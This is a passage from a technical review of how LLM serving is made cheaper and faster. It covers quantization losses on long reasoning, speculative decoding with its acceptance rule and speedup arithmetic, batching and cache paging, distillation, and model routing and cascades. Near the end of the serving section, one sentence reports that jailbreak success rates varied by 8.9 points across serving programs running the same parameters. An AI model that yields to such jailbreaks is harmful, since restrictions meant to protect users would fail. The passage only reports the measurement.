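The extra text did not seem to be useful reasoning. On a programming benchmark, models rounded to 3 bits wrote more steps that nearly repeated earlier ones. The increase was larger on questions that the full-precision model had answered correctly, so repetition in failed answers does not fully explain it. Asking the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps shortened its reasoning by 30 percent on that benchmark, but accuracy fell from 90 to 81 percent.

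Better sample text helped more. With GPTQ at 3 bits, switching from Wikipedia articles to the model's own mathematical reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 28 to 65 percent and cut its reasoning from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Lian and colleagues used this text for their main results, so operators who use generic text when rounding a reasoning model may get much worse results than those in the table.

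### What average scores hide

Rounding seems to do the most harm where a model should be nearly certain, such as when it copies a digit or writes an operator. Its first choice usually stays the same, but the alternatives become a little more likely, and over thousands of tokens the model occasionally picks one. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation in the ReQAT experiments by adding random noise to some of a model's predictions. Adding noise to the quarter of predictions where the model was most certain lowered AIME scores much more than adding it to the least certain quarter.

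A fault like this should matter more in long answers. In the same experiments, reducing a 14-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and cache to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 92.1 to 84.6 percent on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. On answers of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by about half, from 12.9 to 6.3 percent. Harder problems also tend to get longer answers, so length may not be the only cause.

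Some quantized models pass simple checks but fail badly on long tasks. Counathe and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Qwen3.5-9B to NVFP4 with GPTQ. Its average on ten difficult benchmarks fell from 60.9 to 39.4 percent, and it often failed to complete long answers. Yet it scored slightly higher than the original on RULER, a test of finding and using information in a long text, and its most likely next token matched the original's 94.5 percent of the time. A version given ordinary quantization-aware training matched 94.2 percent of the time but averaged 52.6 percent on the benchmarks. Agreement on single tokens is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Other models lost less under the same treatment. Qwen3-8B lost 3.8 points, and a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta lost 2.2.

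Storing the cache in fewer bits can change the generated text within a few tokens. Tang and colleagues compared a 4-bit cache with a 16-bit one on 16 contexts from programming tasks. The most likely token changed at 3.45 percent of positions, and when the model always wrote its most likely token, the two texts diverged after a median of 2.5 tokens. Different text is not necessarily worse, and separate tests of the full Jet-QSparse method, which also skips part of the attention calculation, detected no loss on five benchmarks for either of two Qwen models. However, losses smaller than roughly 1 to 4 points on reasoning and coding, and 6 to 9 points on Terminal-Bench, could have gone undetected.

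None of these experiments measured how rounding affects a model's performance in less common languages, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or how it handles harmful requests it should refuse. Counathe and colleagues warn that rounding may change a model's behaviour and biases, but they did not test for this. An operator who depends on any of these properties would have to test the rounded model directly.

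### How much training recovers

Further training can recover much of the accuracy lost by using fewer bits. In the ReQAT experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 percent on 120 AIME problems at 16 bits and 50.1 percent after plain conversion of its weights, activations and cache to 4 bits. Ordinary quantization-aware training raised the 4-bit score to 58.9 percent. ReQAT, which first trains the model at 16 bits and then trains it again on some of the same worked solutions with rounding switched on, reached 65.6 percent.

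That is well above the original score, but most of the improvement came from the extra training, not from how ReQAT handled rounding. The same amount of training without rounding gave at best 65.5, so ReQAT recovered what rounding had lost but did not make the 4-bit model better than the 16-bit one. ReQAT did less well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 41.9 percent, compared with 48.8 percent with 16-bit training.

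QUASAR tries several ranges for each group's levels at every training step and prioritizes the weights that affect the model's errors most. With QUASAR, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 55.7 percent on the ten benchmarks, recovering about three quarters of what GPTQ lost. The teams that created the two methods also tested them, and using either requires suitable training data and hardware.

### What 8, 4 and 3 bits save and lose

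Storing weights in eight bits roughly halves the memory they need, usually with little loss in benchmark scores. In *K2-Horizon*, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 91.7 to 91.8 percent for the largest model and from 89.5 to 89.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but fell from 85.0 to 83.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Those benchmarks used short contexts. When Tang and colleagues used 8-bit attention to read prompts of 256,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B lost 10 to 14 points on a task that required tracking variables.

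Running a model at 4 bits instead of 16 saves about 70 percent of the memory. When a large model's weights are rounded carefully, the loss in performance is often too small for these experiments to detect. Rounding activations as well makes the model faster but is more likely to harm long reasoning. The memory saved can also make room for a larger model. In the data-engineering tests, the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fitted in about 6.5 gigabytes and passed 80 percent of the time, while the 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needed about 8 gigabytes and passed 69 percent of the time. With only 15 tasks the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that a given amount of memory may be better used for more parameters than for more bits per parameter.

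Storing weights at 3 bits takes only about a quarter less memory than at 4 bits, counting the scales. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B kept its accuracy with GPTQ but wrote 19 percent more reasoning tokens, and every other combination of model and method in the table lost at least 5 points. Training doesn't fully restore the lost accuracy. With QUASAR, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.5 percent at 3 bits, compared with 66.1 at 4 bits and 68.4 for the original model. Three bits therefore make sense mainly when a model would not otherwise fit in memory and a smaller model at 4 bits would do worse.

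## Experiments on faster generation from the same model

Rounding lets a server fetch fewer bytes for each token. Other methods let it produce more tokens per fetch, fit more requests into its memory, or avoid repeating work. Most of these don't change the main model's parameters, and several don't change its answers either, apart from small rounding effects.

### How speculative decoding works

A model writes only one token per pass, but it can check several at once because a pass over existing text gives its predictions at every position. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter writes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The server accepts draft tokens from left to right until one fails, replaces that one, and discards the rest. If none fail, the same pass supplies one extra token. Each check therefore yields at least one token, and at most one more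 than the drafter wrote.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting drafted tokens that preserves the main model's probabilities. If the main model assigns a drafted token probability p and the drafter assigns it probability q, the server accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, the server subtracts the drafter's probabilities from the main model's, sets negative results to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws a replacement token from the resulting distribution.

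For example, the main model might give "cat" 50 percent, "dog" 30 percent and "fox" 20 percent, while the drafter gives them 70, 20 and 10. The drafter proposes "cat" too often, so the server accepts it only five times in seven, which reduces its share to 50 percent. The server always accepts "dog" and "fox", which make up another 20 and 10 percent, and rejects the remaining 20 percent of proposals. "Dog" and "fox" are each still 10 points below the main model's figures, so the server replaces each rejected "cat" with one or the other with equal probability. The final shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent.

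The same argument works for any two models. Accepted proposals produce each token with a probability equal to the smaller of p and q, and replacements add whatever is needed to bring the total to p. A poor drafter wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse. If the main model always writes its most likely token, the rule reduces to checking whether the draft token matches that one.

### When a better drafter pays less

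Let a be the acceptance rate, g the number of tokens drafted per check, and c the time of one drafting step divided by the time of one ordinary step of the main model. If every draft token has the same independent chance of acceptance, then

tokens per check = (1 − aᵍ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

speedup = tokens per check ÷ (1 + gc)

The 1 in the second denominator is the check itself, and gc is the time spent drafting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured a and c for two pairs of models on school mathematics problems, with three tokens drafted each time. Putting their figures into the formula gives:

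| Main model and drafter | a | c | Tokens per check | Time per round, in ordinary steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B with a 1-billion-parameter drafter | 0.75 | 0.125 | 2.73 | 1.375 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter | 0.81 | 0.375 | 3.00 | 2.125 | 1.4 |

The second drafter is right more often, but it is slow compared with the small model it drafts for, so it saves less time. Leviathan and colleagues had found the same when translating English to German with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. A drafter with 77 million parameters had 75 percent of its tokens accepted and made generation 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million had 82 percent accepted but made generation only 1.7 times as fast.

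For those two drafters the formula predicted 3.2 and 2.5, which was close for one and much too high for the other. Among other simplifications, it ignores that acceptance usually depends on the position in the draft. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured acceptance of 92 percent for the first draft token, 68 percent for the second and 38 percent for the third. It is also hard to know c in advance because it depends on the software, precision, batching and hardware, as Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*.

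The most important simplification is the assumption that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one. This is roughly true when memory access limits the GPU's speed, but less accurate for large batches, which already use most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. In the Llama3-70B case, the speedup would fall from 2.0 to 1.15 if the check took twice as long as an ordinary step. If it took three times as long, generation would be slower than without drafting.

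### Measurements on a production server

Liu and colleagues tested speculative decoding on H100 GPUs using vLLM, a widely used serving program, with its usual optimizations enabled. Many earlier tests used research prototypes that handled one request at a time. Liu and colleagues' four main models had between 8 and 106 billion parameters. The six workloads were news summaries, chat, code editing, school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

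The experiments compared several kinds of drafter. Some were separate small models. EAGLE and EAGLE-3 add a small trained layer that takes the main model's internal results as input. Multi-token prediction uses extra output layers trained along with the main model. The n-gram method needs no training. It finds an earlier passage that matches the latest words and copies what came next.

Speculative decoding sped up generation in most settings, but less as the batch grew. With EAGLE on Llama3.1-8B, the speedup on school mathematics problems fell from 1.73x with one request to 1.21x with 128. Rejected tokens slow generation little when the GPU has idle arithmetic units, but on a busy GPU they take capacity from other requests. Running the main model took between 42 and 95 percent of the time, so a faster drafter alone could not have eliminated most of it.

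Some systems draft a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single chain, which raises the number of tokens accepted but also the number checked and then rejected. For a single request to Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, a tree of 21 tokens made generation 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.65 times for a chain of three. At a batch size of 64, the tree was slower than no speculation on all four workloads tested, while the chain still gave a speedup. An operator who chose a method from single-request tests could therefore make a busy service slower.

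The best drafter also depended on the text. Code editing often repeats most of the prompt, and where the overlap was high, copying five tokens at a time gave up to twice the speedup of the EAGLE methods. Copying was usually less effective on other workloads. EAGLE-3 still helped when the model produced long reasoning. At medium batch sizes, it made Qwen3-8B run 1.64 to 1.80 times as fast with reasoning switched on.

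A separate drafter also takes up memory, because it needs its own key-value cache. Adding the 0.6-billion-parameter drafter to Qwen3-8B raised the cache from 144 to 256 kibibytes per token, while adding EAGLE-3 raised it to 148. On a server short of memory, the larger cache would reduce the number of requests that fit in a batch.

### Matching the draft to the load

If idle capacity determines how much speculation is worthwhile, a server can draft more tokens when it is quiet and fewer when it is busy. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to serve its V4-Flash and V4-Pro models. DeepSeek had previously drafted only one token per check, because fixed drafts of three or five tokens reduced a busy server's total output.

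The new drafter writes up to five tokens and estimates each one's chance of passing the check. A scheduler ranks the draft tokens from all current requests from most to least likely to pass. It then uses measured speeds for different batch sizes to choose how many of the top-ranked tokens to check, maximising the expected number of accepted tokens per second. Under moderate load, the scheduler sent about four to six tokens per request to each check, including the one that the main model would have processed anyway. As load rose, it dropped the tokens least likely to pass.

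In live traffic, users received text 60 to 85 percent faster from V4-Flash and 57 to 78 percent faster from V4-Pro than with one-token drafting, at the same total throughput. DeepSeek could also use the gain to lower its costs. At 80 tokens a second per user, V4-Flash's total throughput rose by 51 percent, which would cut the GPU time per token by about a third. At 120 tokens a second, it rose by 661 percent, but Cheng and colleagues don't treat this as a typical speedup because the old system could serve very few users at that speed.

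A company took these measurements on its own system under live traffic, which varies in ways that a laboratory test would hold constant. They still show that drafting can help a large service as well as a single user. The baseline system already drafted one token, so the gain over a system with no drafter would have been different.

### Why published speedups differ

Developers of new drafters often compare them with older ones trained on other data and tested in other software. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these differences using four drafters for Qwen3-8B. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the published speedups of the fastest and slowest drafters differed by 4.60 times the main model's normal speed. The gap fell to 2.84 when the researchers ran the released drafters in the same software, and to 1.53 when they also retrained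 all four on the same data.

Two thirds of the published gap therefore disappeared under the same conditions. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the gap fell from 1.36 to 0.85 and then to 0.23. Buyers who compare speedups from separate papers may be seeing differences in training data and test conditions more than in design.

Zhou and colleagues also found cases where the drafter with more accepted tokens was slower. On the five least predictable of their ten benchmarks, EAGLE-3 produced 3.67 tokens per check, while DFlash, which drafts all its tokens in a single pass, produced 3.19. Yet DFlash sped up generation 2.24 times, compared with 2.05 times for EAGLE-3, because EAGLE-3 takes longer to draft.

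Longer drafts were worthwhile mainly for predictable text on a lightly loaded server. For single requests, doubling the number of tokens per check from 8 to 16 raised the throughput of the one-pass drafters and their close relatives by up to about 20 percent on predictable tasks, but by no more than 2.8 percent on unpredictable ones. With 64 concurrent requests per GPU, these drafters had a speedup of 1.43 to 1.50 with 8 tokens, but only 0.98 to 1.10 with 16. The experiments covered two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters and reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to much larger models.

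Recent improvements to drafting are smaller than the headline speedups. In *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, Le, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the drafter extra computation on tokens it predicted with low confidence. This raised tokens per check by 5.3 to 10.2 percent on average, and speed by 3.5 to 9.2 percent. Wang and colleagues kept training the drafter on live requests. When the traffic changed, this made generation 1.25 times as fast as with a fixed drafter.

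In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026), the drafter prepared for the likely results of the main model's check while that check was still running. Generation was 30 percent faster on average than with the strongest existing methods. But the drafter ran on its own GPU in addition to the main model's four, which is 25 percent more hardware, so users would wait less but the cost per token would hardly change.

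### Keeping the batch full

A server that starts a batch of requests together and waits for all of them to finish wastes much of its capacity when some answers are much longer than others. Suppose one of eight requests needs 1,000 tokens and the other seven need 100 each. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 8,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,700. Continuous batching admits a new request as soon as an old one finishes, which could raise throughput in this example by a factor of up to 4.7. This gain would disappear if all the answers were the same length.

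Processing a long prompt from a new request can delay the next token for other requests. Servers therefore often split prompts into pieces and process them between or alongside the steps that generate tokens. The 127-fold gain in Verma's test of Qwen3-8B, described earlier, came from both continuous batching and sharing each fetch of the parameters, so it doesn't show how much continuous batching adds on its own.

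### Storing and reusing the cache

The number of requests in a batch also depends on how the server allocates cache memory. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a simple server reserves enough space for the maximum. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B had a limit of 8,192 tokens and needed 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so such a server would reserve 1.07 gigabytes per answer. The model's chat answers averaged only about 700 tokens, which need about 92 megabytes, so more than nine tenths of the reserved space would have been empty.

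Paged cache memory, which vLLM uses, divides the space into small blocks. The server assigns a block when an answer needs one and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are, so the blocks don't have to be adjacent. Only the last block of each request is partly empty. By the figures above, the same memory could hold up to about 11 times as many answers, ignoring prompts. Throughput would increase by less, since a larger batch eventually slows each step, and the gain would disappear if most answers ran close to the limit. When long reasoning fills the memory anyway, the server has to pause some requests.

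Paging also makes it easy for requests to share cached values for the same prompt text. If many requests begin with the same instructions or document, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and point every request to the same blocks. Requests can share only the text before their first difference, because each token's cached values depend on everything before it. Putting fixed instructions first and anything that changes last therefore lets requests reuse more of the cache.

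The saving can be large for agents, which send their growing history back to the model at every turn. If an agent takes 20 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 420,000 input tokens without reuse. With reuse, it processes only 40,000 new tokens, and the other 380,000 come from the cache. At the Kimi K3 prices given earlier, the input would cost $1.26 without reuse and $0.23 with it. Output still costs the full price, and the discount depends on the cache being kept from one turn to the next.

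### Reading less of the cache

Batching doesn't reduce the work of reading the cache, but changing the attention layers can. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models store a short compressed row for each token instead of separate keys and values for every attention head. V3.2 added sparse attention, in which a small component scores the earlier tokens against the current one and the main attention calculation reads only the entries with the highest scores. V4, the version used in the DSpark tests, combines this kind of selection with further compression.

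The time these designs save depends mainly on the length of the context. If reading the cache takes 98.5 percent of each step, as estimated for Gemma-4-31B at a million tokens, cutting that time to a tenth makes generation 8.8 times as fast. If reading takes only 10 percent of a step, as it might with a short context, the same cut makes generation 1.1 times as fast.

Even then, each step takes more computation as the context grows, because the component that scores the tokens has to scan all of them. Cheng and colleagues report that typical contexts in DeepSeek's service are far shorter than a million tokens, so their length has little effect on V4's generation speed. The DSpark speedups don't measure the benefit of V4's attention, because both systems in the comparison use it.

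### Which methods can change the answers

In theory, speculative decoding with the exact acceptance rule leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. So do continuous batching, paging and prompt reuse, which only change when and where the server does the same calculation. Leviathan and colleagues also tried a looser acceptance rule. In their translation task, it raised the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times, but it could make some tokens up to ten times as likely as they are under the main model, and others less likely.

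Sparse attention changes the model's calculation. When an operator adds it to a finished model, it only approximates the original calculation and can leave out information the answer needs. The Jet-QSparse tests in the previous section detected no loss but could not rule one out. When a developer trains a model with sparse attention from the start, as DeepSeek does with V4, the operator loses nothing by using it, but there is no otherwise identical model with full attention for comparison.

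Even methods that are exact in theory can change the generated text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

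Liu and colleagues saw this even though they always took the most likely token. Without speculation, chat answers averaged between 674 and 737 tokens depending on the batch size, with no steady trend. Verma found that reusing a cached prompt can also change the text. A user can therefore send the same request twice and get different answers because other people were using the server. These differences don't necessarily make answers worse on average, but they make it harder to reproduce a failure or compare two versions of a system.

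The choice of serving program can also affect safety. A survey by Pape and colleagues, cited by Verma, found that the success rate of jailbreak attacks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions) varied by 8.9 percentage points across programs running the same parameters. Some of the variation came from default settings, which an operator can correct, and some from rounding.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

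Combining two methods that each double the speed alone often gives less than a fourfold speedup. Batching and speculative decoding use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so speculation helps less in large batches. Speculative decoding also overlaps with sparse attention. It reads the cache once to check several tokens, which saves less when the attention layers already read much less of the cache.

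One method can also reduce the speedup from another by making its overhead relatively larger. In the earlier Llama3-70B example, if quantization halves the main model's time per step without affecting the drafter, the ratio of the drafter's time per step to the main model's rises from 0.125 to 0.25. The speedup from speculation then falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Together, the two methods make generation 3.1 times as fast, rather than the 4 times expected from multiplying their separate speedups.

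Combining methods can also increase throughput by more than the product of their separate gains. For example, quantizing a model leaves more memory for the cache, so a server that was short of memory can run larger batches. The result depends on what limited the server before each change, so an operator has to measure the whole combination under its own load.

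## Experiments on smaller models and on choosing a model for each request

Replacing a large model with a small one can save more than speeding up the large one, if the answers stay good enough. Developers can improve the small model through distillation, and operators can use routing or a cascade to reserve the large model for the requests that need it.

### How a small model learns from a large one

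In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. In the simplest method, the developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. This requires only the text of the answers, and the developer can remove wrong ones before training.

The teacher's token probabilities carry more information than its text. After "The meeting is on", the teacher might give Monday 50 percent, Tuesday 30 and Friday 20. A written answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show that all three are reasonable. Training on them reduces

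sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the method is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary.

Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes an attempt and the teacher grades each token. The penalty for a token is ln(q ÷ p), where q is the probability the student gave it and p is the probability the teacher gave it. If the student gave a token a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gave it 10 percent, the penalty is ln 4, or about 1.4. If both gave it 40 percent, there is no penalty. The teacher can grade a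 whole attempt in one parallel pass.

### What distillation gains and what it costs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training favours the successful ones. The team applied each method to Qwen3-8B after first training it on answers from larger Qwen models.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | GPU-hours for the added step |
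|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the compute. The GPU-hour count excludes training the teachers, so a developer without a suitable teacher would need additional compute to train one.

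Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines Lab followed this up in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). Training the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 teacher answers brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent. Lu estimated that reaching 70 percent with more teacher answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the estimate includes generating those answers.

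Simply training a small model on a larger model's answers can work better than using reinforcement learning on the small model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning answers produced with its much larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 and 47.0 percent for the same Qwen model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

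### When a teacher is worth training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the benefit of distillation depends on the computing budget. They trained student models of many sizes on teachers' token probabilities and fitted a formula that estimates a student's prediction error from its number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the teacher's prediction error. In this formula, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's error.

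Using a better teacher improved the student up to a point, but beyond that it made the student worse. The researchers attribute this to a gap in capacity, since a small student can't reproduce everything a much stronger teacher has learned. Distillation outperformed ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which grows with the size of the student. With enough data and computing, a student trained without a teacher caught up.

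If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is therefore usually the better use of the budget. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. The formula predicts a model's error on text after initial training, so it can't be used to predict how well a student will reason after training on worked answers, as in the Qwen and DeepSeek experiments.

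### Small models for one narrow task

Several recent results come from companies that trained a small model for a single job. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out the financial documents that matter for investment decisions. They combined expert-labelled examples with on-policy distillation from strong teacher models. They report that the model did better than frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

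In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha tested a model with 2 billion effective parameters that screens content for pricing policy violations. On 10,000 held-out examples, it matched frontier models at about 1 percent of the cost and answered in less than 100 milliseconds. They trained it on Airbnb's own examples and don't describe it as distilled, so a narrow task with plenty of data may not need a teacher model.

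Filtering the teacher's answers can produce a student that outperforms its teacher. In *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues trained small models on only the high-quality outputs of a large model. They tested the method on data extraction, maze navigation, document search and tool use, and report inference costs up to 30 times lower. The method requires some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. The researchers work for a company that makes software for this process.

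An operator can also get part of the benefit without training anything. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues put relevant examples of the teacher model's work into the student model's prompt. The teacher takes over when the student's repeated answers disagree. On simulated household tasks, this cut the cost per task from 5.9 to 2.4 cents while matching the teacher's accuracy.

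### Do distilled models do well only on benchmarks?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that heavily distilled models are more brittle than others and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, their scores would overstate how far they can replace larger models. The article offers no data for this, but other experiments allow a partial test.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training data.

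The Qwen figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. On-policy distillation raised the score by 22.7 points on AIME 2025 and by 19.4 points on the older AIME 2024, so the gains were not limited to problems that had been public for a long time. However, both competitions test the same kind of mathematics.

Results on less similar tasks are uneven. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models on 15 datasets. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 40 percent of the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On medical exam questions, it scored 35 percent and Llama scored 68 percent. The distilled model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so distillation may not be the cause of its low medical score. A later distilled model from DeepSeek, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 82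 percent on the medical questions.

That later model had a different weakness. It solved 65 percent of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench but only 25 percent of the short programming exercises in HumanEval. Qwen3-8B, which learned from other teachers, scored 68 percent on LiveCodeBench and 62 percent on HumanEval. A model that can solve competition problems can probably write short functions, so the later model may have written its answers in a format the test couldn't score. An operator would still have to deal with such failures.

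These results suggest that a student model improves most on tasks like those in its training material. That fits Epoch AI's description of brittleness, but it doesn't show that the gains disappear on all new work. A stronger test would take distilled and other models with similar benchmark scores and compare them on unfamiliar tasks. Until then, a buyer should test a distilled model on the intended work. The Airbnb example shows that a very small model can be enough for such work.

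### The arithmetic of routing and cascades

Operators who can't rely on the small model for everything can use it for part of the traffic. A router chooses a model before seeing any answer, while a cascade calls the cheap model first and looks at the result. If the check is free, a two-stage cascade costs

cost of cheap model + escalation rate × cost of dear model

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses hypothetical prices in the range that providers charged in September 2026. At these prices, a thousand requests, each with 600 input and 400 output tokens, cost $0.60 on the small model and $15 on the frontier model. If the cascade escalates 20 percent of requests to the frontier model, the total is $0.60 + 0.2 × $15 = $3.60, which is 76 percent less than using the frontier model for every request. A router that sent the same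 20 percent straight to the frontier model would bring the total to $3.48, because it would avoid the small model's failed attempts.

A cascade saves money only if the share of the cheap model's answers it accepts is greater than the cheap model's cost divided by the expensive model's. Here that ratio is 4 percent, so the condition is easy to meet. If the cheap model cost half as much as the expensive one, the cascade would have to accept more than half of the cheap model's answers to save money.

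Hard requests also tend to be longer, so a forecast based on the number of requests can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. At the same prices, sending 2 percent of requests to the frontier model would cut the bill by a factor of 16.9 if all requests used the same number of tokens, but by a factor of only 1.46 if those 2 percent used 100 times as many tokens as the others.

Savings depend most on predicting which requests the cheap model will answer correctly. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and the frontier model 99 percent, and the operator wants 98 percent accuracy. If requests are routed at random, 89 percent of them have to go to the frontier model, which saves only about a tenth of the cost of sending them all there. A more precise estimate of the cheap model's average accuracy doesn't help the operator choose which requests to send to it.

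The second model in a cascade is also likely to do worse than its average, because it receives the requests that the first one failed. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which half the requests are easy and the first model answers exactly those correctly. The second model would answer all the easy requests and a fifth of the hard ones correctly, or 60 percent overall. Applying that average to the requests it receives would predict 80 percent accuracy for the cascade, but the true figure is 60 percent, because those requests are all hard.

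A system with high average accuracy can still fail every time for one group of users. If the cheap model is right on 99 percent of requests, the remaining 1 percent might all be questions about drug interactions. An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy for each important group, or by always sending such questions to the stronger model.

### Many routers did no better than the best single model

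Chen, Zaharia and Zou made cascades well known with *FrugalGPT* (2023). Their system passed a question along a list of models until a small trained scorer rated an answer as reliable enough. They reported that it matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98 percent lower cost. Those experiments used the models and prices of 2023, and later tests against newer models have been less favourable.

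For the cost comparison, Li and colleagues used 13 of their 33 models and 10 of their 21 datasets. These 10 datasets cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. They trained each router on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this for five random splits. GPT-5 was the best single model. The costs are for answering one set of test questions.

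| How the system chose a model | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B for everything | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8% | $150.32 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 69.2% | $126.26 |
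| Cheapest correct model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 85.7% | $23.04 |

HybridLLM and FrugalGPT saved money but scored well below GPT-5. So did the automatic router sold by OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. The router scored 49.7 percent on the nine datasets it could run, compared with GPT-5's average of 65.6 percent, and cost only about a quarter less. It chose from OpenRouter's own list of models, which included GPT-5.

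The best router for cost, Avengers-Pro, is also one of the simplest. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and records each model's performance and cost in each group. It sends each new question to the model with the best record on similar ones. At a setting that matched GPT-5's accuracy, it cost up to 31.7 percent less.

No router did better than using the best model for each dataset. This suggests that the routers mostly learned which model is good at which subject, and that an operator who knows the subject of each request could do about as well with a fixed table that assigns each subject a model. The routers were weak at finding the rare model that could answer a hard question. In a separate test with 20 small models, for 12 percent of the questions, at most three models could give the right answer. Two of the leading routers picked a correct model for only about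 a quarter of those questions.

The perfect chooser's 85.7 percent overstates what a real router could achieve, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, at least one of the 13 models will often be right by chance, and only someone who knows the answer could tell which. The perfect chooser scored 97 percent on GPQA, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5. Some of that gap is probably not due to luck, but these data don't show how much.

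### How many models a cascade needs

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports that cascades with two models achieve nearly all of the available gain. The experiments used eight models, five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring a model's confidence in its answer. Bouchard chose the models and escalation thresholds using half the questions and tested them on the other half. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model that fitted the same budget. Allowing three to five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 points in the others.

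The reason seems to be that a low confidence score often means the question is hard for every model. Escalating it again then costs money without producing a right answer. To test this, Bouchard simulated scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 80 percent for most of the real scores. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for the other models.

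Most of the scores came from probabilities the model computes anyway, and Bouchard counted all the scores as free. Bouchard left out scores that need extra model calls, such as asking a second model to judge the answer. The results therefore apply to cascades with cheap, fairly weak checks. A better check might justify more stages if it did not cost too much.

### Learning when to stop

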